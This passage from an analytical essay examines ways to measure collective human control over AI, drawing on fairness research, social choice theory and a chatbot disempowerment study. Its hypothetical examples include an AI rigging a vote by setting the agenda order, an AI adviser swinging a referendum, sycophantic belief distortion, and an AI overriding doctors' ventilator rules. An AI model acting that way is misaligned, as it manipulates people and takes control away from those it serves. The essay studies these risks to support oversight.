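The company that controls the system is not one of the stakeholders in the model, because it chooses f. A company could therefore score well on every axiom and stop listening to stakeholders the next day, since the axioms test only how a system responds to people and not whether they could make it respond. Bachmann and colleagues also leave open who the stakeholders are and how much weight each should have, though they want people to set the weights democratically.

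### Signs of disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Most of these proposals are still theoretical. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two of their co-authors helped write "Gradual Disempowerment".

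Their definition concerns one person in one situation. She is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic growth ahead of nature, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

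A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures the potential for such distortions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The potential for distorting beliefs is severe if, for example, the chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user's regret at sending a message the chatbot had written.

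| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs were distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user's actions were distorted | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user's value judgments were distorted | None found |

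At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 a day. The risk also depends on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The chatbot seldom invented facts and more often agreed too readily with what users already believed. Many users also asked it to write complete messages to partners or relatives, which they apparently sent unchanged.

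Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because users who regret following advice may never come back to say so. Mistakes by the model that rated the conversations could instead make the figures too high. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The sample covers only one week of one company's product.

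In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with at least moderate potential for distortion got more approval than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance but doesn't establish it, because people may also approve of flattery without relying on it. Conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion also seem to have become more common in that data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kinds of users leaving ratings may have changed.

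The study provides evidence about individual users but little about collective control. Sharma and colleagues explicitly separate a person's empowerment within her situation from whether the world fits her values, so a prisoner who understands her position and acts on her own values can count as empowered. Citizens who understood that their votes no longer mattered could count as empowered too. The rates could also miss a small influence shared by many people. If a chatbot nudged millions of users slightly toward the same view, every conversation might rate as "mild" or lower, yet the combined effect could decide an election.

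### Two towns

Two hypothetical towns each make 100 public decisions a year. In town X, AI makes 95 of them, and residents can reverse any of those by majority vote. In town Y, people make 60. An AI system makes the other 40, which cover most of the budget, and nobody can reverse them.

To compare the measures, suppose every decision has two possible results, such as a library or a pool. In town X, each decision covers 1% of the budget. In town Y, the AI system's 40 decisions cover 80% of the budget and follow a fixed plan, and residents vote on the other 60 decisions.

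| Measure | Town X | Town Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that people take | 5% | 60% | Y |
| Share of the budget that residents can decide or reverse | 100% | 20% | X |
| Empowerment, treating residents as one agent | 100 bits | 60 bits | X |
| POWER, weighting decisions by budget | 100% | 60% | X |
| Power to reach goals, treating residents as one group | 7.6 bits | 7.3 bits | X |
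| Power to reach goals, for each resident separately | 5.6 bits | 6.1 bits | Y |
| Guaranteed share of the budget, if residents check the AI's decisions | 100% | 20% | X |
| Guaranteed share of the budget, if they accept the AI's decisions automatically | 5% | 20% | Y |

Kulveit and colleagues' indicators give mixed results, since counting who makes the decisions favors town Y but measuring whether democratic mechanisms change outcomes favors town X.

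Empowerment counts each yes-or-no choice as 1 bit and ignores the budget. If 45 of town X's AI decisions took effect before residents could reverse them, its score would fall to 55 bits and it would lose its lead over town Y.

POWER also counts the times residents get what they want by luck. In town Y, the AI system controls 80% of the budget. If residents are equally likely to want either result, it satisfies them on half of that share, or 40% of the budget. Residents decide the other 20% themselves, which brings the score to 60%. If the AI system happened to choose what they wanted 90% of the time, the score would rise to 92%, although residents would still control only 20% of the budget.

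Heitzig and Potham's measure ranks the towns differently depending on whether it treats residents as a group or individually. The figures in the table use ζ = 2, ignore delays and count each possible result of each decision as a goal. As a group, residents of town X can reach all 200 results. Residents of town Y can reach 120 through their own decisions, and the AI system's plan produces another 40. For a single resident who can't predict how others will vote, town Y scores higher because the AI system's fixed plan is more reliable than a vote. Since all residents of a town have the same score here, combining their scores doesn't change the ranking.

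Oberman's idea of a guarantee favors town X only if its residents keep checking what the AI does. If they accept its decisions automatically, they can count on controlling only the 5% of the budget that they decide themselves. They can still legally reverse the AI's decisions, but only in the sense that the driver can ignore directions he no longer checks.

The description of the towns isn't enough to apply the other two approaches. Bachmann and colleagues' axioms depend on how AI uses residents' preferences. Town Y's system might have drawn up its plan by asking residents what they wanted and following the majority, while town X's system asks nobody and waits for residents to object. Town Y could then do better in a test of the AI's outputs, but town X would do as well if the test looked at final outcomes, after residents had reversed the decisions they disliked. Sharma and colleagues' method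 would require the residents' conversations with chatbots, and even those wouldn't show who controls the budget.

A year of records from town X might not be enough to tell which row about guarantees applies. If residents reversed no decisions, they may have checked every one and agreed with it, or they may have stopped checking.

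## What carries over from fairness to collective control

Before anyone tried to measure how much collective control people have over AI, several researchers had used fairness to think about how AI should serve a society. Gabriel and Ghazavi, who described biased court tools as failures of social value alignment, argue that AI should follow principles widely endorsed by the people it affects. They also point out that learning values from human behavior, as some alignment researchers propose, raises the question of whose behavior goes into the data, which is familiar to fairness researchers. In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and in some countries they tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people. A car that copied this preference would be hard to defend, even though it would match popular opinion in those countries.

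Andrus and colleagues trace AI safety to fear of extinction and fairness research to concern about inequality. Safety researchers tend to think about distant outcomes in very general terms, while fairness researchers work on particular models with imperfect data. Andrus and colleagues find that both fields risk falling into abstraction traps. In most technical work on self-driving cars, for example, researchers add the cars' effects on traffic and roads to the model without asking whether such cars should become the main form of transport. This account was written in 2021, when AI safety had no conference of its own, so it may not describe the field today.

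*Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) uses fairness audits to argue for judging whole systems. In one child welfare agency, a new model identified high-risk cases more accurately than the existing process, but caseworkers overrode it more often than was justified. Osoba and colleagues suggest mapping an institution's chain of decisions, such as detention, sentencing and parole, to find where a problem enters. They admit that research programs, including their own, often use such maps only to choose individual algorithms to audit.

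Großmann extends the argument to society, where he thinks alignment has to be established again at each level. One study he cites defines an agent as aligned if it follows its own default position, and shows that pressure to conform can still push a whole population of agents to the opposite position.

None of these works compares measuring fairness with measuring collective control. The comparison below is an inference from what is known about each problem, except for the points credited to particular researchers.

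### Where the two problems differ

| | Fairness between groups | Collective human control |
|---|---|---|
| Object judged | A predictor, or the organization that uses it | A whole society, including its AI systems |
| Reference point | Another group in the same records | Nothing outside the society |
| Observable cases | Often thousands of decisions | One society, changing over time |
| Legal basis | Discrimination law | Separate rights to vote, appeal and object |
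| Who can complain | Someone refused a job, a loan or release | Everyone, but often nobody in particular |
| Who would adopt the measure | Employers, vendors, courts and agencies | Governments and companies whose power it might limit |

Fairness researchers learned to distinguish between evaluating a score and evaluating the court that used it. Control is similarly ambiguous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* separates control over an AI system from control over the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply. It adds that control always belongs to someone in particular and exists at a specific level. Residents may control their parks but have no influence over the national army. Anyone measuring control therefore has to specify whose control they are measuring and over what, just as anyone auditing for bias has to specify which groups they are comparing.

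The missing reference point is a harder problem. If voter turnout falls from 60% to 50% as a government adopts AI, no one can observe the same country without AI to see what caused the fall. For local decisions, an analyst can partly solve this by comparing places that adopt a system at different times. Suppose 50 towns automate their permit offices and 50 similar towns don't. The share of appeals that residents win falls from 20% to 12% in the towns that automate and from 20% to 18% in the others. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, automation explains six of the eight percentage points lost in the automated towns. The method works much less well for national taxation or a shared culture, because every town is subject to the same change.

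The number of cases also limits how well researchers can test a measure. ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 defendants with their later records. A permanent loss of human control would happen at most once, and confirming a prediction of it would come too late to be of much use. Researchers can check whether an indicator predicts smaller losses, such as a council's inability to cancel a contract, but they would have to assume that it also works for the largest ones.

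Discrimination law gave fairness researchers a list of protected attributes and gave employers a reason to take the research seriously. Constitutions protect votes, and administrative law often lets people appeal decisions, but these rights don't set a minimum for how much influence a population must keep. Bachmann and colleagues point to the European Commission's expert guidelines, which call for human agency and oversight. Those guidelines apply to individual AI systems, so every system in a society could meet them while the population lost influence overall.

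A defendant with an unfair score has a personal grievance that a court can remedy. If every resident loses a little influence, nobody loses much more than anyone else, and residents may not notice the loss. Organizations also have less reason to adopt a measure of control than a measure of fairness. An employer can satisfy a bias audit and keep its hiring software, but a good measure of control might show that a ministry or an AI company has too much power. The easiest measures to adopt will probably be those that a company can run on its own product, just as test makers kept checking individual test questions after the wider debate about fairness had ended.

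### What social choice theory rules out

The best-known impossibility result about collective decisions is much older than AI. Suppose a town has one site and three possible uses for it:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Library | Pool | Park |
| One third | Pool | Park | Library |
| One third | Park | Library | Pool |

Two thirds of residents prefer the library to the pool, two thirds prefer the pool to the park, and two thirds prefer the park to the library. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't determine a best option.

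In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, whatever those individual rankings are. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
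- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Peter Eckersley applied theorems from social choice theory to AI in 2018. As Großmann reports it, he found that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable condition people might place on it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to give an AI system one formula for what humanity wants. It doesn't rule out human control of AI, because a town without a consistent collective ranking of its options can still choose a library and later replace it.

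Arrow's problem does affect how to measure control. If the town votes on two options at a time, whoever sets the order can choose the result. To get the library, an AI system could first put the pool against the park, which the pool wins, and then the library against the pool. A different order would produce the pool or the park. Residents make every decision by a binding majority vote, so the town would get a perfect score on a measure that counts such votes, even though the AI system picked the winner. This can't happen with only two options, which is one reason simple voting examples can make control look easier to measure than it is.

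### Why some societies can't be ranked

Oberman identifies a different limit. He starts with the set of futures that someone can bring about, and counts one position as at least as powerful as another if its set contains everything in the other's. In symbols, position x is at least as powerful as position y when

V(x, u) ≥ V(y, u) for every possible set of wants u

where V is the best result the person can achieve by the standard of those wants. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide which wants are likely or important, but it leaves many pairs unranked. In Oberman's example, one person is wealthy but housebound and another is poor but mobile, and each can do things that the other can't.

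Suppose the residents of one town control housing but not policing, and the residents of another control policing but not housing. If an analyst gives housing 70% of the weight and policing 30%, the first town scores 70 and the second scores 30, while an analyst who gives policing 70% gets the opposite result. A single number for control therefore includes a judgment about what matters, even if that judgment isn't explicit in the formula.

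Oberman also shows that all measures that respect this partial ranking order the pairs it ranks in the same way. If a council loses its veto over rents and gains nothing in return, its power cannot increase on any such measure. It may therefore be easier to detect a pure loss within one society than to compare two societies. But AI usually brings new abilities along with the losses, and then the result depends on the weights again.

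### Whether control has a base-rate theorem

The base-rate theorem showed that several definitions of fairness conflict whenever groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect. There seems to be no published equivalent for measures of collective control, though a proof may exist under another name. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists Arrow's theorem, the alignment results and the fairness theorem together as proved trade-offs, but includes no theorem about collective human control.

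Their survey does include limits on control in general. Under the "law of requisite variety", for example, a controller can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as its own range of responses allows. A council that can only accept or reject an AI system's whole budget can't correct one line of it. The law sets a condition for control, but it doesn't imply that different measures of control conflict.

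The nearest recent result concerns accountability. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, consider groups of people and AI agents that act together, such as a hospital in which an AI system reassigns ventilators against the doctors' rules. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among the individual agents:

- An agent is responsible only if it helped cause the outcome.
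- An agent's share of responsibility can't exceed its ability to foresee the outcome.
- At least one agent has more than a trivial share for every type of outcome.
- The shares add up to the whole.

They prove, within their model, that no division of responsibility can meet all four conditions once the AI agents are autonomous enough and people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. A simplified example shows how two of the conditions can conflict. If four agents take part in a decision and each can be responsible for at most 20% of the result, their shares add up to at most 80%, so at least a fifth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

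Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that their theorem depends on more assumptions than Arrow's. They tested the mathematics on 3,000 simulated groups, not on real institutions. The theorem also doesn't rule out shared responsibility, which courts already use when they hold several defendants jointly liable for one harm. Accountability is only part of control, because residents who can't work out whom to blame for a bad permit system may still be able to vote to shut it down.

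A conflict between two ways of measuring control is easy to construct, however. In the vote between a library and a pool, Heitzig and Potham's measure favored an AI system that always builds the library when it scored residents one by one, and favored the vote when it scored them as a group. The same conflict arises in any large vote whose result is uncertain. If p is the chance, from one resident's point of view, that the library wins, then with ζ = 2 the vote adds

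p² + (1 − p)²

to the sum that determines her individual power. Unless p is 0 or 1, this is less than the 1 that the AI system's fixed plan adds.

The two versions stop conflicting only if everyone knows in advance how the vote will go, much as the conflict between fairness definitions disappears when prediction is perfect. That exception wouldn't count as control under the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, which covers only goals that are not a foregone conclusion.

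This arithmetic covers one formula and one kind of vote and is not a general theorem. The base-rate theorem also had more effect than a similar proof about control would have today, because courts, companies and reporters already relied on the definitions it showed to be incompatible.

### The five traps in measures of control

Andrus and colleagues apply the abstraction traps to AI safety as a field. The traps also reveal problems in particular measures of control.

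Oberman's index of loss is open to the framing trap because it covers only one person and one adviser. Suppose 10,000 residents are evenly split before a referendum, and each follows the same AI adviser 5% of the time. If the adviser recommends a yes vote, about 250 of the 5,000 opponents switch, and yes wins by about 500 votes. The adviser has decided the referendum, even though each resident has lost little by the index and would have stayed within a 5% cap on reliance.

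Bachmann and colleagues designed their participation test for particular AI systems, and it might not be portable to a whole country. The test removes one stakeholder's preferences at a time and checks whether she would have got a better answer by staying silent. This can reveal a problem in a chatbot with ten stakeholders. In a country of ten million people, removing one person's preferences would almost never change a decision, so the government's AI would pass whether it followed the majority or ignored everyone. An auditor would have to remove the preferences of large groups instead.

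The formalism trap appears in one of the conditions behind Heitzig and Potham's measure of a population's power. They require that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave the total unchanged, so that the measure focuses on people with little power. The total would fall if the new person used her power to restrict others, because their scores would fall, but it would stay the same if she could restrict them and the model predicted that she wouldn't. The formula therefore leaves out part of what "control" means to anyone who thinks that living at the mercy of a benevolent ruler is itself a loss of control.

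A measure can also change the behavior it is meant to track, which is called the ripple effect trap. The indicators in "Gradual Disempowerment" include the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand their laws. A parliament under pressure to improve that indicator could cut a bill from 200 pages to 20 and leave the details to an agency that writes its rules with AI. The indicator would improve, but the law would be harder for voters to follow.

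Anthropic's study of its chatbot's conversations shows how a measure can encourage solutionism. A company that finds signs of distorted beliefs can retrain the chatbot and measure again. But a town can't learn from those rates whether it should have kept an advice office with human staff. Bachmann and colleagues explicitly guard against this trap by making whether to build the system at all the first decision they would open to collective input.

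### The case for formalizing early

Whoever applies a vague rule has to decide what it means. Andrus and colleagues give the example of the European Union's data protection law, which left requirements such as consent badly underspecified. Powerful companies proposed their own standards and won enough acceptance for them before the law could catch up. A law that required "meaningful human control" without a way to test for it would give AI companies the same opportunity, so they may define the term first if researchers wait for a better definition.

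Early definitions also force people to say what they disagree about. An official who promises to "keep people in charge" has to decide whether that means people make most decisions themselves or can reverse the decisions AI makes. In fairness research, such questions brought computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists to the same conference, where critics of the definitions could also publish. Collective control needs at least as wide a mix, since it also involves economics and political science.

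Dai and Xiao offer a way to begin without agreeing on one definition. In fairness, they would keep several inconsistent metrics, set an acceptable range for each, and attach a document that explains what each one measures and whose values it reflects or omits. They don't discuss collective control, but a town with an automated permit office could try the same approach:

| Question | Acceptable range |
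|---|---|
| Can staff run the office without the AI system? | For at least five working days, tested every year |
| How soon can the council end the contract? | Within 90 days |
| How many objections does an official answer within a month? | At least 95% |

These requirements can conflict, because a week without the system may delay answers to objections. The council could accept 90% in the month of the test, but would have to explain that choice in public. Each of the three figures concerns a power that residents could otherwise lose without noticing, though none captures collective control.

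Dai and Xiao also argue that conflicting metrics make it harder to game any one of them. Their evidence comes from machine learning, including a medical imaging example in which adding a privacy requirement reduced a model's performance by 2% on its own hospital's test data but raised it by 5% at outside hospitals. That gives some reason to avoid optimizing a single number, but it doesn't show that a ministry couldn't manipulate three indicators at once. One objection is that the benefit comes from the metrics' diversity, not their inconsistency. Dai and Xiao reply that diverse metrics will almost inevitably be inconsistent, so removing the conflicts would also remove some of the diversity. Großmann agrees that people can build useful systems under conflicting objectives, but replies that somebody still has to keep making value judgments about those objectives.

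### The case against formalizing early

The main danger is that a convenient proxy becomes the goal. Hospitals used medical costs to stand for medical need because they had the bills, and fairness researchers kept using COMPAS data after its flaws were well known. For control, the convenient data are chatbot transcripts and labor statistics, which are weak evidence of whether a population could still change its government's direction. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Brcic and Yampolskiy list it as unproved, but the fairness record gives reason to take it seriously.

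A second objection is that using a formula lets experts decide a political question. Gabriel and Ghazavi report that critics of published principles for ethical AI similarly see them as promoting a limited and "expert-driven" view. The objection is more serious for control than for fairness. Experts could choose a fairness definition alone and still produce fair decisions, but if they alone decide what counts as people being in control, people have already lost control of one important decision. For instance, the exponent ξ in Heitzig and Potham's formula determines how many people's gains can outweigh one person's loss of power, yet few voters could recognize it as a political choice.

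AI may also change the standard by which people judge it, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". People who use AI systems every day may come to accept more decisions by machines, and would then tell a survey that they felt in control. This is a reason to distrust any definition based on satisfaction. It is also a reason to write some definitions down early, so that people can later compare their standard with one from before the change. They might still decide that the old standard was wrong, but they would know that they had abandoned it.

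Timing matters more for collective control than it did for fairness. Amsterdam could test a flawed system, measure the bias and go back to its caseworkers. If the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is right, people will lose the power to adopt and enforce a measure as they lose the influence that the measure is meant to protect. That favors starting before anyone has a good general theory, with narrow measures that are easy to replace. A single official index of human control would be a poor start, because governments and companies would organize themselves around it before anyone knew whether it worked.

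Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a citizens' council, advised by experts, could decide questions such as how much weight each group's preferences should have. Such a council could also choose and revise the measures. That would answer much of the complaint about experts, but only if officials had to act on the council's decisions. Amsterdam's committee of welfare recipients had no such power, so the city could continue with Smart Check over its objection.
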